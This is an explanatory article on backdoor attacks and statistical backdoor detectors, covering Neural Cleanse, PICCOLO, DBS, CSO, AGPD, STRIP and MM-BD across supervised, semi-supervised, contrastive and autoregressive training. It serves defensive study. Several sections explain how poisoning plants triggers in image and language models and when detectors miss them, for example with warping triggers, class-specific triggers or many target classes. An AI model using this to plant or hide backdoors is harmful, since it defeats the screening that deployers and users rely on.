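# Why statistical backdoor detectors fail when the way a model is trained changes

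## What is a backdoor, and how do the main ways of training a model differ?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model learns during training and shows only when its input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a sticker in a photograph, a phrase in a paragraph or a colour tint over a whole image. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor.

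Many tools for finding backdoors are statistical detectors. They measure some quantity in a model or a training example, such as a gradient, a loss or a pattern of internal activity, and flag outliers. Researchers designed most of them for classifiers that learn from labelled examples. Many models now learn in other ways, which can change what the measured quantity means or leave no such quantity to measure.

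### One backdoor in images, one in text

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network on 8,612 images of US traffic signs, sorted into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They added copies of some stop-sign images with a small yellow square pasted on, and labelled those copies as speed-limit signs. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. On clean images its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. The researchers then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it. The network classified the photographed sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

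Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added a few documents to the training text in which a trigger phrase came before gibberish. The trained models wrote gibberish after the trigger and coherent text otherwise. At every model size, 100 such documents were too few but 250 were enough, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In another experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German.

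The backdoor target is the output the attacker wants, which was "speed limit" in one case and gibberish or German in the other. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that carry the trigger. It can be tiny. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens (words or word fragments). The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the backdoor target, which was 90.3% for the yellow square. For text, researchers have to decide what counts as success. Souly and colleagues counted changes of language in the German experiment and measured the rise in perplexity for gibberish. Perplexity measures how improbable the generated text is, token by token, according to a language model.

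### What the attacker controls and what the defender can see

Those two things make up the threat model. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes three common situations, in which the attacker has progressively more power and the defender has less. A developer who trains on a dataset from the internet may take in poisoned examples, but still controls the training and can clean the data. A developer who sends data to an outside platform can't observe the training, but can inspect the model that comes back. A developer who downloads a finished model, or only queries one over the internet, has to accept the model as the supplier built it.

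Gu and colleagues considered outsourced training, in which a user hands over an architecture and a dataset, receives trained parameters, and accepts them if accuracy on held-out images is high enough. The held-out images carry no trigger, so a backdoored network passes. Research on encoders, models that turn an input into a vector of features, covers a similar range of attackers. *DEFUSE* (2026) considers one who can only add poisoned items to an unlabelled dataset and one who runs the whole training process.

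The kind of detection that is possible depends on what the defender has access to. Model-level detection judges whether a whole trained model has a backdoor. It was the main focus of TrojAI, a US intelligence community research programme that began in 2020. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain that the programme chose this focus because organisations get models from vendors and public repositories, often without access to the training data.

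Sample-level detection gives a verdict on a single training example or input. *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) assumes a defender who has the training set, knows the training algorithm, and wants to delete the poisoned examples before they do harm. *DEFUSE* aims to screen inputs while a model is in use. Results from sample-level detection do not transfer to model-level detection, or vice versa. A correct verdict that a model contains a backdoor does not identify the examples that put it there, and a buyer who never receives the training examples cannot use a method that sorts them.

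Sample-level detection also depends on how the attacker treats labels. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger and changes the label, as with the stop signs, so anyone who looks at the image and label together can see the mismatch. In clean-label poisoning, the label stays correct, so a picture of a bird with a trigger is still labelled "bird". This is harder for the attacker because a model that can recognise the bird from its ordinary features is likely to ignore the trigger. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) points out that the poisoned images therefore have to be hard to classify without the trigger. A later survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), describes clean-label triggers as working through a model's feature representations rather than through label text. When the training data have no labels, the distinction between dirty-label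 and clean-label poisoning doesn't apply, and the attacker can change only the inputs.

### Four losses

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower a number called the loss. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Lie Detector*, write the loss on a poisoned dataset in a form that covers every kind of training discussed here:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}[\ell] \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{poisoned}}[\ell]$$

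Here $\alpha$ is the poisoning rate, $\ell$ is the loss on one example, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the clean or the poisoned examples. Poisoned examples affect the parameters only through $\ell$, the same loss used for the clean examples, so the trace they leave depends on the choice of $\ell$.

**Supervised learning** uses cross-entropy on given labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

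Here $N is the number of training examples, $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is its label in the training data, and $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters. $p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability the model gives to that label. When this probability is close to 1, the example adds almost nothing to the loss, and as it falls towards 0, the loss grows without limit. A classifier produces a probability for every class, and together these probabilities are its posterior. The backdoor target is one of the classes, so a defender who does not know which one can try each in turn, since the set of classes is small and fixed.

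**Semi-supervised learning** has a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, let the model label the rest itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{semi}} = \ell_s + \lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{b=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\big[\max q_b \ge c\big]\,\big(-\log p_\theta(\hat{y}_b \mid \mathcal{A}(u_b))\big)$$

The first term, $\ell_s$, is the supervised cross-entropy on the labelled examples. The second term covers $M$ unlabelled images $u_b$ and has weight $\lambda$. For each image, the model computes class probabilities $q_b$ from a slightly flipped or shifted copy, and the most probable class becomes the pseudo-label $\hat{y}_b$. The model is then trained to predict that pseudo-label from $\mathcal{A}(u_b)$, a heavily distorted copy of the same image. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the model's confidence reaches the threshold $c$ and 0 otherwise,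 so low-confidence pseudo-labels add nothing to the loss. Sohn and colleagues used a threshold of 0.95 on most of their datasets and reached 88.61% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, with four labels per class.

The backdoor target is still a class and the model still has a posterior over classes, but a poisoned example gets its label from a different source. An attacker who controls only the unlabelled images cannot label any of them "speed limit". The model must predict that label itself, with enough confidence to pass the threshold, before the image has any effect through the second term.

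**Contrastive learning** can do without labels entirely. In SimCLR, the method of Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, each step takes $N$ images and makes two randomly altered views of each by cropping, blurring and changing colours. For views $i$ and $j$ of the same image the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

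The vector $z_i$ is the network's output for view $i$, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way. The sum runs over all $2N$ views in the batch except view $i$. The constant $\tau$, called the temperature, controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Training lowers the loss by making the vectors for two views of the same image more similar and the vectors for views of different images less similar.

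Most people now call this loss InfoNCE. The name comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), which defined the loss slightly differently. *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes the discrepancy and follows the common usage.

The fraction inside the logarithm is a probability, and the loss is a cross-entropy. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) describes InfoNCE as multiclass classification over a set of samples, where the task is to pick out the positive one. The "classes" are the other views in the batch, so a contrastive model doesn't have a posterior over fixed labels such as "stop sign", as a classifier does. With 4,096 images per batch, a size Chen and colleagues used, there are 8,191 candidates, and they change with each batch.

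After training, Chen and colleagues discard the last part of the network and keep the encoder, which outputs a representation, a vector of activations with no class attached. There is no posterior over classes until someone trains a classifier on top of the encoder. The backdoor target is therefore a position in feature space, usually near the representations of inputs from a category the attacker has chosen. In Pan and colleagues' threat model, the attacker never touches the labelled data used later, and the classifier learns which class to assign to that position from the user's own clean labels.

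**Autoregressive learning** trains a model to predict each token of a sequence from the ones before it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AR}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The sequence has $T$ tokens, $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to that token given all earlier tokens. Each term is an ordinary cross-entropy, with the vocabulary in place of the classes. The model therefore gives a posterior only over the next token, and this posterior changes with every token it generates. There are too many possible whole replies to list, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ different replies of 20 tokens.

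The backdoor target is text, but often not one fixed string. Souly and colleagues generated their gibberish at random, so the poisoned documents shared a trigger but had different text after it. For the language switch, the target could be any German sentence.

### Semi-supervised and self-supervised are different things

Semi-supervised learning has some labels, and the model guesses the rest. Self-supervised learning has none: the training target comes out of the data, for instance from the fact that two crops belong to the same photograph. Contrastive learning as SimCLR does it is self-supervised. (Next-token prediction is too, in this broad sense, though papers on backdoors tend to list it separately.)

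Semi-supervised and self-supervised learning are easy to confuse, partly because both are abbreviated "SSL". Sohn and colleagues use the abbreviation for semi-supervised learning, and Pan and colleagues use it for self-supervised learning. Some methods also combine the two. Chen and colleagues pre-train an encoder without labels, fine-tune it on 1% of the labels, and call this semi-supervised. Some papers, including *Lie Detector*, report "semi-supervised" results for experiments on contrastive models that involve no pseudo-labels. The difference matters for backdoor detection because a detector that uses a model's posterior over classes can be applied to a FixMatch model but not to a bare SimCLR encoder, which doesn't produce one.

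### Why false positives matter

A detector's true positive rate is the share of poisoned items it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean items it flags. An item is a model or an example, depending on what the detector checks. Most detectors give each item a score and flag those above a threshold the user picks, so lowering the threshold raises both rates. The AUC (area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate) doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned item scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, and random guessing gives 50%.

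TrojAI first ranked detectors by the cross-entropy of their stated probabilities. According to Reese and colleagues, the teams spent much of their effort calibrating those probabilities, even though the yes-or-no answers behind them were often right. Switching to AUC removed that problem, but AUC doesn't account for how rare backdoors are among the models a user will actually check, which the user needs to know.

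Suppose that 10 of 1,000 models contain a backdoor, and that a detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. It catches 9 of the 10 backdoored models, but it also flags about 50 of the 990 clean ones. Only 9 of the roughly 59 flagged models therefore contain a backdoor. For even half of them to contain one, the false positive rate would have to fall below 1%.

On 500 backdoored and 500 clean models, about 95% of the same detector's alarms would be right. Benchmarks are much closer to this second case. TrojAI built 19,264 models for its tests, roughly half of them with backdoors. Wang and colleagues tested on 20 clean and 20 backdoored image classifiers for each attack, and 10 of each for larger models. Using equal numbers is a sensible way to measure the two rates, but 10 or 20 clean models are too few to measure a low false positive rate precisely. A detector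 that wrongly flags 5% of clean models on average would flag none out of 20 more than a third of the time.

False alarms also have causes other than chance, and Reese and colleagues call them a major issue throughout the TrojAI programme. A poorly trained network that keeps confusing two classes can look much like one with a backdoor between those classes. So can a sound network that is vulnerable to an adversarial example, an input altered after training to cause an error. The TrojAI test teams tried to make their models accurate and robust enough to exclude such cases, but the teams building detectors still had to add filters against them.

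False positives are a bigger problem when a detector screens individual training samples, because the poisoning rate replaces the 10 in 1,000 and can be much lower. Souly and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of text. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, there were about 155 million clean ones. A detector with a 5% false positive rate would flag nearly 8 million clean documents and find at most 250 poisoned ones.

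## How do gradient-based detectors look for a trigger?

A gradient measures how fast a result changes as each number it depends on changes. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to a model's parameters. A defender with a finished model can compute the gradient with respect to the input instead. That gradient shows how to change each pixel of an image to raise the probability the model gives to a chosen class.

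Trigger inversion uses many gradient steps to search for one small change that makes the model assign every image to the same class. The result is used to judge whether the model as a whole has a backdoor. Other gradient-based methods compare the gradients of individual training examples to find the poisoned ones.

### Neural Cleanse

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, built one of the earliest trigger-inversion detectors. It needs the model and a set of correctly labelled clean images, but no poisoned examples. The idea is that a trigger is a shortcut. To make a clean traffic-sign model classify every sign as "speed limit", one would have to repaint much of each image. In a backdoored model, a small yellow square is enough. Let $\delta_k$ be the smallest change that sends all images to class $k$, and $|T|$ the size of the trigger. If the backdoor target is class $t$, then

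$$\delta_t \le |T| \ll \min_{k\neq t}\delta_k$$

By definition, a backdoor's trigger sends images to class $t$, so $\delta_t$ is no larger than $|T|$. It is an assumption, however, that $|T|$ is far smaller than the change any other class requires.

Neural Cleanse describes a candidate trigger with a pattern and a mask. The pattern $\Delta$ is an image of the same size as the input. The mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel position. Where it is 0 the original pixel stays, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it:

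$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. A real sticker either covers a pixel or doesn't, but allowing partial coverage lets gradient descent grow or shrink the mask gradually.

For a chosen class $t$, the search looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

$$\sum_{x\in X} -\log p_\theta(t \mid x') \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

Here $X$ is the set of clean images. The first term is cross-entropy with class $t$ in place of the correct label, so it is low when the model assigns the altered images to $t$. The same mask and pattern have to work for all the images, whereas an adversarial example only has to work for one. The second term is the sum of the mask values, which is the number of pixels the mask covers if every value is 0 or 1. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms. Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that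 more than 99% of the clean images end up in class $t$.

The defender repeats the search for every class. For a face-recognition model that recognizes 1,283 people, each search took 14.6 seconds on average, and all of them together took 5.2 hours. Stopping the searches early, then completing them only for the 100 most suspicious classes and 100 random ones, cut the total to 1.3 hours.

The detector can flag a backdoored model even if the trigger it recovers differs from the attacker's. In a model of German traffic signs, the real trigger was a white square of 16 pixels, and the search found a mask of size 14.71 in the same place. In one face-recognition model, the attacker had built the backdoor around particular neurons and used a trigger of 3,481 pixels. The search found a working trigger of size 311 in a different part of the image. The detector flagged both models because it uses only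 the size of the mask.

### The anomaly index

The search returns a mask for every class, including clean ones, so the defender has to decide whether the smallest is unusually small. If $s_k$ is the mask size for class $k$, the anomaly index is

$$\text{index}_k = \frac{|s_k-\mathrm{median}(s)|}{1.4826\times\mathrm{MAD}}, \qquad \mathrm{MAD}=\mathrm{median}_k\,|s_k-\mathrm{median}(s)|$$

MAD stands for median absolute deviation. The factor 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

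Suppose a ten-class model gives mask sizes of 98, 102, 95, 110, 105, 99, 101, 97, 104 and 25. The median is 100. The distances from it are 2, 2, 5, 10, 5, 1, 1, 3, 4 and 75, and their median is 3.5. The denominator is therefore 1.4826 × 3.5, or about 5.19, and the last class has an index of 75 / 5.19, or about 14. An ordinary standard deviation would work less well because the value 25 would inflate it so much that the same class would lie just under three standard deviations from the mean.

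If the backdoored class's mask size were 92 instead of 25, the median and the MAD would stay the same, but the index would fall to 8 / 5.19, or about 1.5. Neural Cleanse would then miss the backdoor, even though the class would still have the smallest mask of the ten. To be flagged, its mask would have to be smaller than about 89.6.

A very small mask can also go undetected if the mask sizes of the clean classes vary a lot. If the clean classes have sizes of 40, 55, 70, 85, 100, 115, 130, 145 and 160, a backdoored class with a size of 25 has an index of only 1.2. The index therefore depends on the clean classes' mask sizes as much as on the backdoored class's.

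More classes give a better estimate of the normal spread but also more chances of a false alarm. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the centre, which would be about 29 of 1,283 classes. Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged 23 classes in the backdoored face-recognition model of that size, but none in the clean version.

### Searching for words instead of pixels

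Words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can. A text classifier uses each token's numeric ID to look up an embedding, a vector that represents the token. This lookup has no gradient, so a detector can't use gradients to search over the tokens directly.

Searching for an embedding directly doesn't solve the problem, because almost all possible embeddings correspond to no token. A typical BERT model (a widely used text model) has about 30,000 tokens, each represented by a vector of 768 numbers. In *PICCOLO*, Liu, Shen and colleagues describe a model whose trigger was the word "immensity". A search found an embedding that changed the model's output on all 20 test sentences, but the real word nearest to it, "lankan", worked on only 25% of them.

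PICCOLO and a related method, DBS (dynamic bound-scaling), search over weights on the vocabulary. The weights can change smoothly, so gradient descent works on them. At the end of the search, one weight should be 1 and the rest 0. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes both methods as searches for a mask much like the one in Neural Cleanse, except that this mask selects a token or word from the vocabulary.

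In DBS, which Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, each position in the candidate trigger is a weighted average of all the token embeddings. The weight on token $j$ is

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(w_j/T)}{\sum_k \exp(w_k/T)}$$

The search changes the numbers $w_j$, and the temperature $T$ controls how evenly the weights are spread. At a high temperature, the loss changes smoothly, but the search tends to settle on a blend of many tokens that flips the model's output without being a word. A low temperature puts nearly all the weight on one token, but the loss has many local minima where the search gets stuck.

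DBS starts with a high temperature and halves it as long as the loss stays low. If the loss gets stuck at a higher value, DBS multiplies the temperature by five, up to a cap, adds random noise to the $w_j$ and tries again. It does this because backdoor training has already pushed the loss on triggered examples close to zero, so a candidate with a high loss can't be the real trigger.

Unlike Neural Cleanse, DBS flags a model if the lowest loss for any class is below a threshold, which Shen and colleagues set using models they knew to be clean or backdoored. Neural Cleanse's anomaly index would be useless for many text classifiers because they have only two classes, such as "positive" and "negative". The two mask sizes are equally far from their median, so both classes always have an index of 1 / 1.4826, or about 0.67.

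PICCOLO searches for triggers made of whole words. The trigger "immensity", for example, consists of three tokens, "im", "men" and "sity". An older method searched for each token separately and found "im", "van" and "duty", which don't form a word and worked as a trigger on only 70% of sentences. PICCOLO assigns probabilities to about 7,000 common words and converts them into token probabilities by matrix multiplication, so the three tokens of "immensity" become more or less likely together.

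A trigger may also be a long phrase, and recovering all of it is unrealistic. PICCOLO first tests whether any of the most likely words, alone or in pairs, changes the output on more than 90% of sentences. If none does, it checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to one of them. It trains a small linear classifier to detect the word from the vector the model uses to summarise a sentence. It then compares the classifier's weights with the parts of the vector that most affect the model's output, and flags the model if their dot product exceeds 170. The dot product was 193 for a model with a seven-word trigger and 119 for a clean model.

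This approach can also find some triggers that aren't fixed words. In one attack, the trigger was a sentence structure, such as an opening clause with "when you". Phrases like that became much more common in the poisoned training data, so the model learned to associate the words themselves with the backdoor target, and PICCOLO could recover them. In tests on TrojAI models, PICCOLO and DBS each classified about nine in ten models correctly.

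### What trigger inversion assumes

Whether the defender can list the possible targets depends on what the model predicts. A classifier for 43 traffic signs needs 43 searches, one for each possible target. If the trigger works only on images from one class, a defender may have to search every pair of source and target classes, or 1,806 searches. For a model that writes text, no list of possible targets exists.

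To search for a trigger, the defender must be able to write a loss towards each possible target. This loss doesn't have to be the one used in training, but the finished model must have an output to which the defender can apply it. A classifier trained on pseudo-labels has such an output, but a bare encoder doesn't, so the defender would first have to guess which position in feature space the attacker chose. *LMSanitator* (2023) reports that PICCOLO and DBS struggle to converge on backdoors planted in a language model before it is given a classification task.

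Gradient-based detectors rely on the loss sloping towards the trigger. Whether it does depends on the loss function and on how the model represents its input. A low loss at the trigger doesn't guarantee a downhill path to it. This is why DBS, which searches for text triggers, needs to change its temperature during the search. The problem can also occur with images. According to *Pick your Poison* (2023), Neural Cleanse can get stuck in a local minimum and miss the simple patch triggers it was designed to find.

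**The real trigger is unusually small.** Whether this holds depends mainly on the representation, meaning which features the model uses to tell classes apart and how much of the input has to change to imitate them. For German traffic signs, Neural Cleanse stopped detecting white squares once they grew beyond 14 × 14 pixels, about 19% of the image. In the face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, it detected squares covering up to 39%. Wang and colleagues explain that more classes generally mean larger masks for the clean ones, so a larger trigger can still be unusually small by comparison.

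Some triggers have no meaningful size in pixels, such as a warping trigger, which slightly bends the whole image. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) found that the triggers recovered for such attacks were small for both clean and backdoored class pairs.

The search can also find small triggers in too many classes for them to stand out as outliers. When more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes were backdoor targets, the search still recovered the right triggers, all smaller than those of the clean classes. But there were enough small masks to distort the median and the MAD, so the anomaly index no longer identified them reliably.

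Detectors can also make the opposite error and flag a clean class because it has strong features of its own. *Pick your Poison* describes a recovered "trigger" that looked like an aeroplane and made a model predict "airplane". The search had worked, but it found a picture of the class instead of a backdoor trigger.

### Separating a trigger from the features of its class

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) addresses this last error. It starts from the observation that a clean class gets its score only from its own features, while a target class also gets a contribution from the trigger. If the search avoids the features of the class it is testing, a clean class should have little of its score left.

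They show this first for a simple linear classifier, in which the score for class $k$ is the dot product $w_k\cdot x$. The weight vector of a clean class is a weighted sum of its own training examples. The weight vector of the target class $t$ has an extra part that comes from a poisoned example $b$:

$$w_k=\sum_i \gamma_i x_i^{(k)} \quad (k\neq t), \qquad w_t=\sum_i \gamma_i x_i^{(t)}+\alpha b$$

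The weights $\gamma_i$ are zero or positive, and $\alpha$ is positive. If a detector looks for the input of length 1 with the highest score for each class, a clean class with strong features may score as high as the target class. If the detector also requires the input to be at right angles to every clean example of the class under test, every clean class scores exactly zero. The target class's highest score is then the length of whatever part of $\alpha b$ is at right angles to its clean examples, so the target class stands out.

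A deep network isn't linear, so the actual method, class subspace orthogonalisation (CSO), adds a penalty to the search:

$$C_t(x')=\frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{x\in D_t}\max\big(0,\;\cos(h(x'),\,v_t\odot h(x))\big)$$

Here $h$ is the model's representation, $D_t$ is a small set of clean images of class $t$ (Yang and colleagues used ten per class), and $v_t$ is a learned mask that picks out the features characteristic of that class. The penalty is high when the altered image resembles class $t$ in those features.

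They added the penalty to several detectors, including Neural Cleanse and MMBD (2024). MMBD searches for any input that gives the largest margin between one class's score and the next-highest score, on the grounds that models tend to overfit to triggers. It uses no mask or measure of trigger size. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on CIFAR-10. For a backdoored model, a verdict counted as correct only if the detector also named the right target class.

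| Detector | Clean models | Small patch | Warping trigger | Clean-label attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 72 | 90 | 26 | 0 |
| Neural Cleanse with CSO | 70 | 100 | 54 | 4 |
| MMBD | 86 | 82 | 90 | 30 |
| MMBD with CSO | 96 | 92 | 88 | 76 |

The tests were deliberately hard, with each poisoning rate about as low as the attack allowed. CSO made Neural Cleanse better at finding backdoors, but it did not reduce false alarms on these models. On 40 classes from the Tiny ImageNet dataset, Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged clean models in 90% of trials without CSO and 72% with it.

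MMBD with CSO did much better, with a false positive rate of 4% on CIFAR-10, though that figure comes from only ten clean models, each tested five times.

CSO also assumes that the model represents the trigger separately from the ordinary features of the target class. Yang and colleagues found that the two were generally only weakly correlated. When they built the trigger from the target class's own features, MMBD with CSO still detected at least 90% of backdoored models.

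*CSO-LLM* (2026) extends the method to large language models and recommends that the search exclude tokens typical of the class being tested. A word like "wonderful" can push a review towards "positive" without any backdoor, so a search that allows it may raise a false alarm. With these refinements, the detectors rely less on the assumption that only a backdoor makes a class unusually easy to reach. They still need a list of classes, because CSO needs clean examples of each class and MMBD needs a score for each.

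### Comparing the gradients of single examples

The other kind of gradient-based detection examines individual training examples. The defender trains a model on the data and computes a gradient for each example to find the ones that differ from the rest. An early version, *Poison as a Cure* (2019), used the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. In theory, this gradient should be large at the trigger's pixels, but the raw gradients were too noisy to reveal the trigger, so the method had to filter them first.

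Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, use a different gradient. Their method, AGPD, takes the score that the model gives to an example's label, before the model converts its scores into probabilities. It then measures how that score would change with the activations in one layer:

$$g(x,y)=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{a=1}^{H}\sum_{b=1}^{W}\frac{\partial f_y(x)}{\partial h_{a,b}(x)}$$

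Here $f_y(x)$ is the score for label $y$, and $h_{a,b}(x)$ is the vector of activations at one position in a layer of height $H$ and width $W$. The result is an average over all positions.

A backdoored model produces similar activations for a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with the trigger, because it has to put both in the same class. But the two images are very different, so Yuan and colleagues expected the gradients for the two images to point in different directions. In their tests, the gradient directions separated poisoned from clean examples more clearly than the activations did.

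AGPD first uses the gradient directions to find the target class. For each class, it takes one example known to be clean as a reference and measures how widely the gradients of the other examples spread around it. A class with an unusually wide spread, judged again by the median and the MAD, is a likely target. Within that class, AGPD then removes the examples whose gradients point away from the reference and towards the most distant gradient. It repeats this until the distribution of the remaining examples settles.

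Across 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, AGPD had an average true positive rate of 96.66% and a false positive rate of 0.17%. The poisoning rate was 10% in most of these attacks and 5% in the clean-label ones, so the poisoned examples formed a large group within their class. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the true positive rate was still around 90% for most attacks.

AGPD needs very little clean data. Even with one clean example per class, it found more than 90% of the poisoned examples in many of the attacks. But it needs a label for every training example, both to choose the score it differentiates and to decide which examples to compare, so it can't be used on an unlabelled dataset. Like Neural Cleanse, it also needs most classes to be clean. When every class was a target, no class had an unusual spread, and Yuan and colleagues had to use a fixed cut-off instead.

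## How do detectors use a model's predictions, losses and internal features?

Instead of gradients, a detector can use a model's predictions, its loss on each training example, and its internal activations, all of which the model produces during normal training or use.

### Predictions on blended images

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses a classifier's predicted class probabilities to screen inputs while the model is in use. An attacker usually wants a trigger that works on any image. Such a trigger should still work on a blend of two images, and STRIP tests for this.

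STRIP makes several copies of an incoming image and blends each one with a different clean image. In a demonstration with handwritten digits, Gao and colleagues blended a clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, and the model's predictions varied. They then added the backdoor's trigger, a small square, to the 8, and the model classified every blend as a 7, the backdoor's target.

To turn this into a score, STRIP computes the entropy of the posterior for each blend and takes the average:

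$$H(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i^{(n)}\log_2 p_i^{(n)}\Big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of blends (100 in most of the tests), $K$ is the number of classes, and $p_i^{(n)}$ is the probability of class $i$ for blend $n$. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread. With ten classes, it is highest when each class has a probability of 0.1, which gives $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits. If one class has a probability of 0.991 and the other nine have 0.001 each, the likely class contributes 0.013 bits and the others about 0.090 together, for a total of about 0.10 bits.

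STRIP flags an input if its average entropy is below a threshold. The defender sets the threshold using only clean images, usually so that 1% of them would fall below it. The threshold therefore depends on how confident the model usually is about blended images. For one CIFAR-10 model, clean images averaged 0.97 bits and the threshold was 0.28, so STRIP would flag an image with an average entropy of 0.10 bits. For one model trained on handwritten digits, clean images averaged only 0.196 bits and the threshold was 0.026, so an image with the same entropy would pass.

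The formula's result also doesn't depend on whether the predicted class changes from one blend to the next. If a model classified ten blends of a clean image as ten different digits, each with a probability of 0.991, the average entropy would still be 0.10. For STRIP to work, blending a clean image must make the model unsure, not just change its prediction.

The main assumption is that the trigger works regardless of what else is in the image. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Demon in the Variant* that this assumption fails if the trigger works only on images from one class. Blending in a random image weakens the features of that class, so the trigger may stop working.

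STRIP doesn't need the training data or the model's parameters, but it does need a fixed output layer that gives probabilities for the same classes on every input. The blending is easier to replace. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) describes the same test with any suitable perturbation, and Gao and colleagues suggest replacing random words in a text, but both versions still need a fixed set of classes.

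### The gap between logits

MM-BD (also written MMBD), which Yang and colleagues combined with CSO, judges a whole model by its logits, the scores that a classifier computes before converting them into probabilities. For each class $c$, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, search for the input with the largest gap between that class's logit and the next-highest one:

$$r_c=\max_{x}\Big[g_c(x)-\max_{k\neq c}g_k(x)\Big]$$

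Here $g_k(x)$ is the logit of class $k$. The search needs no clean images and covers all possible images, including ones that look like noise. It starts from 30 random images, follows the gradient uphill from each, and keeps the largest gap it finds.

Wang and colleagues explain with a linear classifier why the target class should stand out. Suppose that after training, the correct class of every clean example leads all others by at least $\tau$, and that the target class does the same on every poisoned example. A clean stop sign then has a lead of at least $\tau$ for "stop". When the attacker adds the trigger $v$, "speed limit" has to lead by at least $\tau$ instead. The trigger must cancel the old lead and create a new one, so

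$$(w_t-w_s)\cdot v \ge 2\tau$$

where $w_t$ and $w_s$ are the weight vectors of the target class and the source class. By itself, the trigger gives the target class a lead of at least $2\tau$ over the source class. For a clean class, the same reasoning guarantees a lead of only $\tau$.

Both figures are lower bounds, so a clean class could still have a larger gap than the target class. For deep networks, the evidence that the target class has the larger gap comes from experiments. The trigger looks much the same in every poisoned example, whereas natural objects such as birds vary a lot. Wang and colleagues argue that the network therefore overfits to the trigger, which raises the target class's logit and lowers the others.

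To decide whether the largest gap, $r_{\max}$, is abnormal, MM-BD fits a distribution to the gaps of all the other classes and computes a p-value:

$$p = 1-H_0(r_{\max})^{K-1}$$

$H_0(r_{\max})$ is the share of the fitted distribution below $r_{\max}$, and $H_0(r_{\max})^{K-1}$ is the probability that $K-1$ values drawn from that distribution would all be below $r_{\max}$. MM-BD flags the model if $p$ is below 0.05, which requires $r_{\max}$ to be above roughly the 99.4th percentile of the fitted distribution with ten classes and the 99.9th with 43. Neural Cleanse uses the same cut-off regardless of the number of classes. However, MM-BD has only nine values to estimate the distribution from when there are ten classes, so its p-values are rough.

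MM-BD assumes that only a backdoor gives one class an unusually large gap. Wang and colleagues violated this assumption by training a model on clean data with an extra loss term that rewarded a large gap for one class. The model's test accuracy was normal, at 91.42%, but MM-BD flagged it as backdoored with a p-value of $1.2\times10^{-11}$. Severe class imbalance can also cause a false alarm, because a model may become overconfident about the most common class.

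Other changes to training do less harm. Differentially private training adds noise to limit how much a model learns from any one example. It made the gaps smaller for all classes, but MM-BD still detected all five backdoored models trained this way. Because MM-BD compares the classes, it can still work when a change affects them all similarly.

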